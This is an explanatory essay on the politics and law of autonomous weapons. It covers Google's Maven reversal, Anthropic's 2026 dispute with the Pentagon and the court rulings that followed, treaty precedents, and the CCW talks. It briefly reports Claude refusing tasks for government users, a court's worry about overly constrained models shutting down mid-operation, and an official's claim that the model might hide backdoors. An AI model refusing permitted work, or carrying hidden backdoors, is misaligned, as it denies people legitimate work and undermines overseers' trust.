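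The pledge covers only the weapons themselves. Someone can publish a better object detector or build decision-support software without breaking the pledge, even if an army later puts the detector in a drone. Nobody checks compliance. The people most willing to sign are the least likely to have built such weapons anyway, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how much work the pledge prevented. The pledge is probably more useful to an employee who wants a reason to turn down an assignment. In 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed an internal letter urging the company to end its military contracts, but it did not.

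### Google's protest, ban and reversal

In 2017 Google agreed to help with Project Maven, which then used AI to label objects in drone video for human analysts. The system was not an autonomous weapon, but thousands of Google employees signed a letter in spring 2018 demanding that the company cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned.

In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired the next year. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons "or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. It said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could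 not be sure the work would fit its principles. The Maven contract was reportedly worth only $9 million to $15 million at first, so Google potentially gave up much more revenue by leaving the cloud competition.

Google's restraint did not last. In 2022 it won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion across four companies. In February 2025 it deleted its list of prohibited uses, including the ban on weapons, after six years and eight months. Hassabis and another executive explained the change by citing a global competition for leadership in AI, which they argued democracies should lead. Hassabis did not clearly break the 2018 pledge, because dropping a ban is not the same as building an autonomous weapon. But the two executives were justifying the end of the ban with the same possibility of a race that the 2015 letter had given as a reason for restraint.

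Google's employees had more power than outside critics because the company needed their skills and had little money at stake in Project Maven. But the employees won only a company policy, which executives could later change without their consent.

### Anthropic's two limits

Unlike Google's protesters, Anthropic wanted military work. The fullest account of its dispute with the Pentagon is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic passed an 18-month security vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited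 lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

These limits were purely contractual. After delivery, Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, change the model, or shut it down. Like Meta's licence for Llama, the limits relied on the user's promise, but the Pentagon's promise was more reliable because the Pentagon had lawyers and an ongoing relationship with Anthropic.

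In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's objections in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary responsible for research. He wrote that Anthropic's model, Claude, was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that limiting surveillance to "lawful" uses was too weak a safeguard, because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

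The reliability argument is narrower than the 2018 pledge because it stops applying once a model is reliable enough. A company that objects mainly on this ground may therefore end up building autonomous weapons. Amodei has written publicly that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence. But Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so its objection was not purely technical.

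### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the Pentagon argued that private companies should not dictate how the military operates. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more carefully that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system, commanders are left unsure what they can do with it.

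This is a reasonable worry. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to do that during an attack. Also, voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

However, the argument supports choosing another supplier better than it supports punishing this one. The word "lawful" also gives little protection where no law applies, and American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

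At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would treat it as a danger to national security. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential to national security, to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

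On 26 February Amodei publicly refused. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence.

Michael then wrote a four-page justification dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. In it, he called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain backdoors. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

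### Two rulings on two laws

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic under two laws, and each has its own route through the courts. Anthropic challenged the label under a 2010 law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans, before Lin in San Francisco. Challenges under the other law, from 2018, must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September the appeals judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon, in D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Pentagon.)

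| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 2010 law on military procurement | 2018 law on federal procurement |
| Source of the risk, in the law's words | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | Prompt notice and a later chance were enough |
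| Result | Label void, wider bans blocked | Label stands |

The D.C. Circuit did not overturn Lin's ruling, because it was reviewing a different label and does not hear appeals from courts in California. That label still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's contracts and subcontracts, so Anthropic's victory over the other one does not restore its Pentagon business. But Lin's ruling lets contractors use Claude in work unrelated to the Pentagon and stops agencies from enforcing Trump's government-wide ban.

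The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws, but they also reached opposite conclusions about the government's motive when they considered whether it had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech. Lin relied on the timing and on what Trump and Hegseth had written. The parties had negotiated politely for months under limits the Pentagon had previously accepted, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin called the measures "illegal and baseless", but added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

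The appeals court majority in Washington worried about Claude's behaviour, citing the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Claude had already refused tasks for government users. Lin noted that the Centers for Disease Control had met such refusals because it used the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

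Anthropic can't switch Claude off remotely, but a model could still refuse an order because of its training, so the majority's concern is not absurd. But the two limits were contract terms, and removing them would not have changed the training. Government lawyers also told Lin that their concern about hidden changes to the model applied whatever the contract allowed. The fear of an unexpected refusal is therefore a reason to test the model thoroughly, which the Pentagon was already doing before each deployment.

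The majority also wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while the law's legislative history suggests Congress had different threats in mind.

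On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label remains in force for now.

### The terms rivals accepted

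Anthropic's rivals faced the same demand. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Musk's company xAI reportedly accepted that standard for classified work in February, although Musk had signed the 2018 pledge.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allows the military to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction adds little to existing rules, since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve every attack and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

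OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons. This restriction is more meaningful because jamming would cut a drone off from a distant data centre. But the restriction would not stop a model in the cloud from choosing targets and sending them to drones before launch. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety arrangements as "safety theater".

The companies differ in who decides when the limit applies. Anthropic wanted a fixed prohibition that the Pentagon could change only with Anthropic's agreement, while OpenAI's clause depends on rules the government sets.

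### Does another supplier simply step in?

Hegseth's remark about other vendors is the core of the replacement argument. The argument is that if one supplier refuses, another takes the contract, so the army gets the weapon anyway and the company that refused loses any influence over how it works.

The argument that another company will do the work if one refuses is stronger when many companies are capable of it. Suppose there are six, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all six refuse is 1 in 64. Even if each has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all six do is only 53%.

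After Google left Project Maven, Palantir took over much of the work, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion. Google's departure may have slowed the project for a while, but the US military still used Maven in the Iran war.

When a researcher or company refuses weapons work, the replacement may be slower, more expensive or worse. The effect of the refusal depends on the gap between the army's first and second choices. If the first company would charge $100 million and the next best charges $130 million for the same system, the refusal costs the army $30 million. If the second company also needs an extra year, the refusal gives governments another year to negotiate.

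The Pentagon's instructions allowed 180 days to remove Claude from military systems, which gives a rough idea of the delay in Anthropic's case. Hegseth's threat to force Anthropic to supply Claude suggests that he didn't think the alternatives were quite as good. Six months could matter in a close race, but it is short compared with the decades that armies keep many weapons. There is also no public evidence that the Pentagon was about to put Claude in an autonomous weapon, so the refusal may not have delayed one.

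### Scarce expertise and what researchers think

Refusal is most effective where few people can do the work. Only a handful of companies can train a model as capable as Claude, but a small armed drone doesn't need one. Refusals by leading AI companies could therefore do more to slow the development of command software, or of large swarms that need complex planning, than of the cheap drones that worried Russell most.

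Surveys suggest that many researchers would refuse weapons work but far fewer object to all military work. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Catherine Aiken and colleagues at Georgetown University asked 160 American AI professionals about Pentagon-funded projects, and only about a quarter viewed them negatively.

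The two results are compatible, since most Pentagon projects are not autonomous weapons. Both surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have made weapons work more acceptable. Respondents may also have had stronger views than people who did not answer.

Even if all of the 58% refused, the effect would depend on how many people a project needs. Out of 1,000 qualified researchers, 420 would remain. A project that needs 50 could hire them without much trouble, though it might have to pay more. One that needs 500 would have to train new people or persuade some who objected.

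### A norm, and the price of keeping it

Refusal could also discourage weapons work by making it disreputable, so that each company finds it easier to say no because others have. This seemed possible for a few years after 2018, but then companies loosened their rules one after another. OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, Meta allowed American defence agencies to use Llama that November, and Google dropped its weapons ban in February 2025. Their competition resembles a security dilemma, since every company that starts selling to the military makes it harder for the others to abstain.

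The norm against weapons work has lasted better among employees than among companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic, even though their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. Employees who are hard to replace can still influence what their companies build, as they did in 2018, but they now have to persuade executives who have already signed military contracts.

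The government has also made refusal more expensive. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions" of dollars, at least ten times that amount. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons.

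Lin's ruling removed the most expensive threat, the ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. But the supply chain risk label remains and can still deter other companies. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. A smaller company might reasonably decide that it can't afford to risk being labeled.

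### When only one side can refuse

Even a successful refusal slows only the country where it happens. Chinese companies work under a policy of military-civil fusion and would probably find it much harder to defy their government in public, let alone sue it. If American engineers refuse and Chinese engineers can't, the United States may be the only side to hold back. Google's executives made a version of this argument when they dropped the company's weapons ban.

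One-sided restraint can still slow an arms race, as it does in Richardson's equations, but only if the rival notices it and believes in it. Chinese planners who followed the Anthropic dispute saw an American company refuse to let its model run autonomous weapons. They also saw the Pentagon punish the company and sign a deal with its competitor within hours, which gave them little reason to expect American restraint.

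## Blinding lasers, landmines and germ weapons: what earlier bans achieved

A treaty can keep a government from having to give up a weapon alone, because each government gives it up on the understanding that its rivals will too. The closest precedent for autonomous weapons is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. States agreed to the ban before any army had used the lasers widely, and they did it under the CCW, the convention they now use to discuss autonomous weapons.

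### The laser rifle

By 1995 eight countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had reportedly worked on laser weapons (Human Rights Watch, *Blinding Laser Weapons*, 1995). The United States had at least five prototypes and had sent two to the Gulf War, where soldiers did not use them. The one closest to mass production was a laser mounted on an M16 rifle. The US Army described it as a device for disabling enemy optics, but binoculars contain nothing for a laser to disable, and their lenses concentrate the beam on the user's retina. According to the army's own figures, the weapon could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet away.

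The Chinese arms company Norinco was already marketing a similar weapon. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) quotes the company's sales leaflet, in which one of the main uses listed is to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes.

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, but in 1986 most governments still thought they were science fiction. The ICRC held four expert meetings to show that they were real. In 1994 it published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban and only the American delegation opposed any ban.

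The American position changed within nine months. In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten US laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry. Norinco's sales effort had also shown that the United States would not be the only country with these weapons. The Pentagon still signed a $16.8 million contract for the first 50 laser rifles on 31 August. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind permanently and would support negotiations, and in October it cancelled the rifle.

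In *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (1995), the military analyst William Arkin (not the roboticist Arkin) reported that a Pentagon official said blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. The lack of a requirement probably mattered more than the discomfort. The United States had spent an estimated $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one, and Human Rights Watch concluded from interviews with people in the programmes that the lasers would add little to existing weapons.

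### What the protocol forbids and permits

The protocol prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only one of their combat functions. The ICRC pressed for the wording about combat functions because French delegates took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with another purpose. The protocol also bars states from transferring the weapons to anyone. Austria had pointed out that a member could otherwise sell them to a country that had not joined.

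The protocol still lets armies use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily or kill them. It also doesn't prohibit blinding someone by accident while using a laser for a legitimate purpose. The most disputed exemption is for lasers aimed at optical equipment. William Arkin considers it a loophole that leaves soldiers with binoculars unprotected. Doswald-Beck, who worked on the protocol for the ICRC, argues that the exemption can't apply to binoculars, because blinding the person behind them is the direct effect of the attack, not a side effect.

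Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four objected that a ban on production would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, so the protocol has no inspections. FAS, an American scientists' association, points out that the protocol does not stop a state from developing or stockpiling the weapons.

### How well the laser ban has held

The protocol came into force in 1998 and has at least 109 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) called it by far the most successful ban on a new type of weapon, even though she is sceptical about banning autonomous weapons. She wrote that no party had violated it and that no state had ever used permanently blinding lasers in war. The second claim is doubtful, since American military intelligence thought it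 "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s. Norinco reportedly built about 22 of its weapons before stopping in 2000. Since the ban, however, there has been no confirmed case of an army using such a weapon to blind people permanently.

China has come closest to breaking the ban on blinding lasers. In December 2015 its official military newspaper reported that the country had been updating its "blinding laser weapons". Futurism's *Chinese Military's Blinding Laser Weapons Violate International Agreement* called this a clear violation. It may not have been one, because the protocol prohibits using and transferring the weapons but not owning them, and the newspaper may have meant dazzlers rather than blinding weapons.

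Chinese forces have dazzled American and Australian aircraft with lasers since at least 2018, according to SeaLight's *Gray Zone Tactics Playbook*. In February 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding a crew. A Facebook user's claim that a Chinese laser had permanently blinded a Filipino soldier was false, according to VERA Files' *NO report of Chinese ship hitting BRP Sierra Madre personnel with laser* (2026). China seems to be using lasers aggressively, but not in ways the protocol forbids.

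The line between banned blinding lasers and legal dazzlers is fairly easy to police because the injury is evidence. If the victims recover their sight, the laser was probably a dazzler. Wounds don't show whether a weapon was autonomous, since a drone that chose its own target causes the same wounds as a drone with a pilot.

### Landmines: a ban without the largest powers

The 1995 conference was mainly meant to tighten the rules on landmines, but it deadlocked on them. The CCW works by consensus, so supporters of a ban negotiated their own treaty outside it. The 1997 treaty outlaws the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. It had 166 parties at its peak, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

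The treaty may still have influenced the United States. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that American forces used banned mines only once after 1997, in Afghanistan in 2002, and that the United States transferred none until it supplied them to Ukraine in 2024.

An anti-personnel mine is in effect an autonomous weapon that targets people. The Mine Ban Treaty bans mines that the victim sets off but allows those that a soldier detonates by remote command. More than 160 states have therefore already accepted that a person must decide on each attack with this one simple weapon.

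Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines, in December 2025, and Finland followed on 10 January 2026, as Ukrinform reported. Poland gave notice that it would leave in February. All five border Russia, whose minefields helped to stop Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive.

*Legality and Reality* (2026), a paper from the Estonian defence institute ICDS, explains why Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty when they did. The treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is at war. Ukraine, unable to leave, announced that it was suspending the treaty, and the other members rejected this. The rule was meant to hold states to their promise when it mattered most, but it also gave Russia's neighbours a reason to leave while they were still at peace.

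In December 2025 Hegseth also lifted most American restrictions on mines. Mines and similar explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people that year, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The withdrawals came too late to explain the rise, which ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes mainly to Myanmar and Syria.

### Germ weapons and missiles: trust and inspection

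The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire category of weapons but has no inspections. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. In the repeated game, a state that can cheat unnoticed for 14 years gains from cheating unless it values next year's payoff at about 95% or more of this year's.

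The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme, even when it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. President Nixon had renounced the weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. They were slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so its restraint didn't depend much on Soviet honesty.

The superpowers took more care to verify limits on nuclear missiles. Early agreements relied on satellites to count them, and later ones added inspectors on the ground. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whatever warhead they carried. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) says that limiting only nuclear-armed missiles would have allowed more conventional ones but been harder to verify.

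That treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it. Inspections can reveal cheating, but they can't preserve a treaty that governments no longer want. New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but these stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

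### Scoring autonomous weapons

Five conditions help to explain these results.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Germ weapons | US–Soviet missiles | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Yes | Disputed | Mostly | No | No |
| Clear line | Mostly | Yes | Blurred by defensive research | Yes | Not yet |
| Public revulsion | Strong | Strong | Strong | Fear of nuclear war | Moderate |
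| Verification | None, but injuries are evidence | States report their stockpiles | None | Satellites and inspections | Very difficult |
| Great-power consent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, for a time | No |

The military value of autonomous weapons is the biggest obstacle to banning them, and Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important factor in whether states want a ban. Jamming in Ukraine has shown why armies want weapons that can work without a link to a human operator. Governments can't agree on a definition of autonomous weapons, so it is unclear which weapons a ban would cover. Many people find the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill repugnant, but they may feel differently about a machine that defends an invaded country. Inspectors would struggle to verify compliance because an army could change a weapon's software after they leave. The United States, Russia and China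 have not agreed to a ban.

Crootof uses a longer list and is similarly pessimistic. Of twelve conditions that favour a successful ban, she finds that autonomous weapons meet only one, an active civil society campaign.

None of the earlier treaties met every condition. The ban on blinding lasers has lasted without inspections because the weapons had little military value. Missiles had great military value, but inspections made it possible to limit them. Autonomous weapons are difficult to restrict because they are valuable and hard to inspect.

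### Biological weapons or submarines?

Russell and the Future of Life Institute find hope in the treaty against biological weapons, which biologists broadly supported. Russell expects autonomous weapons to become cheap weapons of mass destruction. If they do, the great powers have a selfish reason to ban them, because they already have expensive weapons of mass destruction and would lose the most if everyone else could afford some.

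A similar argument worked for lasers. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, experts warned in 1991 that rich countries would keep their monopoly on blinding lasers for 20 or 30 years at most. This helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons than if everybody did.

The comparison with germ weapons is strongest for swarms that hunt people. It is much weaker for drones that sink warships, because an army can aim them more precisely than a disease and nuclear weapons can't sensibly do the same job. The Soviet breach of the germ weapons ban also complicates the precedent, because small drones are at least as easy to hide as a germ laboratory.

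Sceptics prefer to compare autonomous weapons with submarines and bombers. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. But a submarine has no room for prisoners and is easy to sink on the surface, so commanders abandoned the rule in the Second World War.

Limits on bombing cities failed after an accident. Scharre and Lamberth write that Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared retaliation. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake, and Britain bombed German cities in return. An autonomous weapon that misidentified its target could end a period of restraint in the same way.

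In both precedents, states restricted how submarines and bombers could be used but did not ban them, and Scharre and Lamberth find that such rules tend to fail in wartime. They suggest that complete bans on both might have worked, which is hard to believe of aircraft that every major army wanted. For autonomous weapons, they propose copying the missile treaties by banning all small armed drones, regardless of how autonomous they are. Inspectors could check such a ban, but Ukraine would have to give up the weapon it depends on most.

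A ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people would resemble the laser protocol more closely. Armies gave up permanent blinding partly because they could still use dazzlers, which serve much the same purpose. Drones with terminal guidance are a similar substitute for autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would also still allow guns that shoot down missiles, the weapons for which Crootof's point about superhuman reaction times is strongest.

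Such a ban would be easiest to agree on before armies come to rely on the weapons. Perry could cancel the laser rifle easily because the army had ordered only 50. Even Ukraine would not yet lose much from one, because people still choose most of its drones' targets.

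## The treaty talks in Geneva, 2013 to 2026

Most governments say they want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, yet after 13 years of talks in Geneva they have not begun to negotiate one. Some of the strongest military powers don't want one, and the CCW's rules let any one of them block it.

### How one state can stop 127 others

The CCW is a framework convention from 1980 with 128 parties. Five protocols contain its rules on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The newest, on explosives left behind after wars, dates from 2003, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

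The parties decide by consensus and in practice don't vote. The chair asks whether anyone objects to a proposal, and one objection stops it. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 1% chance of objecting, a proposal would pass about 28% of the time.

Russia has a reason to block the talks even though it could stay out of any protocol they produce and not be bound by it. A treaty can make a weapon disreputable even among states that never sign, as the landmine treaty did for a time in the United States. Lawyers might also cite the text as evidence of customary law, which binds all states. Turkey was worried enough about this to put on record in September 2026 that its acceptance of a draft was not evidence of customary law.

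Deciding by consensus keeps the countries with the most advanced weapons in the talks. The United Kingdom's *Working paper* (2025) calls the CCW "a vital forum for states with diverse military and humanitarian objectives". A majority vote could produce stronger rules, but the states that most need to follow them would probably not join.

### From guiding principles to a two-tier proposal

In November 2013 the parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and informal meetings began the next year. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which any party can attend (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirm, among other things, that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for their use. Like the Asilomar principle, the guiding principles were easy to accept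 because they did not rule out any particular weapon.

Many states now favour a more specific proposal with two tiers, which the ICRC sets out in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026):

1. Prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable, meaning that users cannot sufficiently understand or foresee their effects, and those that target people.
2. Restrict all other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration, scale and situation, so that people keep control over the use of force.

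In 2023 the parties asked the experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", a phrase that the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) repeats. This wording let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one work on the same text. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The parties' annual meeting that November lasted 31 minutes, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records. A year after the 42 countries' declaration, more than 70 countries called the draft a sufficient basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

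The need for consensus also meant that any state could reopen any paragraph of the draft until the last day. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The December 2025 draft limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, but that limit was gone by the summer of 2026.

The experts adopted their elements on 4 September 2026. Their main achievement was a common description of the weapons. The group's Dutch chair explained, in a United Nations transcript, that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It excludes a weapon if the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen the time of the attack and the particular target, or a particular group such as one formation. Choosing only a class of targets is not enough to exclude the weapon. This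 test is close to the Pentagon's rule. A drone that uses terminal guidance to hit a truck its pilot has picked is therefore excluded.

### A ship's gun and a drone that hunts people

The ICRC wants to add two rules that the experts left out. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would prohibit autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The second rule would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships.

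A ship's gun that shoots down missiles is autonomous when it fires without waiting for approval. It passes both of the ICRC's tests because its target profile, a small object approaching at high speed, doesn't represent a person, and a missile is always a military object. The second tier still applies, so the crew would switch on the automatic mode only when they expect an attack, limit it to the sky around the ship, and have a sailor ready to stop it. They might have to leave it off near a civilian air route.

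A drone that searches for soldiers fails the first test, however accurate it is. Suppose it never mistakes a civilian for a soldier, but can't recognise when a soldier is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. If that is true of 3% of the soldiers it finds, about 30 of every 1,000 attacks will be on people the law protects. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which this risk would be insignificant. It also fears that police would use such weapons and that criminals would obtain them.

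A drone that hunts tanks would remain legal even though it kills the crew, because a tank stays a military object while a soldier can become protected within seconds. A drone that searches for buses would be illegal, because the same bus may carry troops in the morning and civilians in the afternoon.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference was supposed to decide what to do with the experts' text. On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. In its resolution the previous year, the General Assembly had asked only that the experts complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority, but it can't order the CCW to do anything.

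Three proposals were under discussion before the conference. Peru's ambassador, who was due to chair the relevant committee, had drafted one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a faster timetable (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*), and the United States proposed a slower one.

| | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
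|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's draft | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument, legal form undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, 16 November, in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had announced its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist reports that the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument.

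The majority then gave up its demands one at a time. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a "protocol" became an "instrument" during the final night. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, the proposal was to "elaborate" an instrument, and it no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

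The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the most detailed account of the final document in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) ("No agreement to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons; drafting to continue until 2028"). The experts are to draft, by consensus, a text that specifies how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should carry out those laws. They will also consider whether the law needs further development and recommend whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. In 2027 they will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. The parties also endorsed the September elements, but failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference.

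A diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). That seems fair. The experts will now write a whole text instead of a list of elements, and they have two years instead of the five the United States wanted. But Russia or the United States can block the result in 2028, as they could in 2026.

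### What the major powers want

The American government argues that a non-binding text is easier to revise as technology changes, and that states can apply it at once without ratifying anything. It also says that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. It has preferred practical guidance for some time. Its statement *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) proposed that the experts catalogue the risks of these weapons and ways to reduce them.

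Russia says that existing law covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must weigh humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its head of delegation reportedly said in November that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

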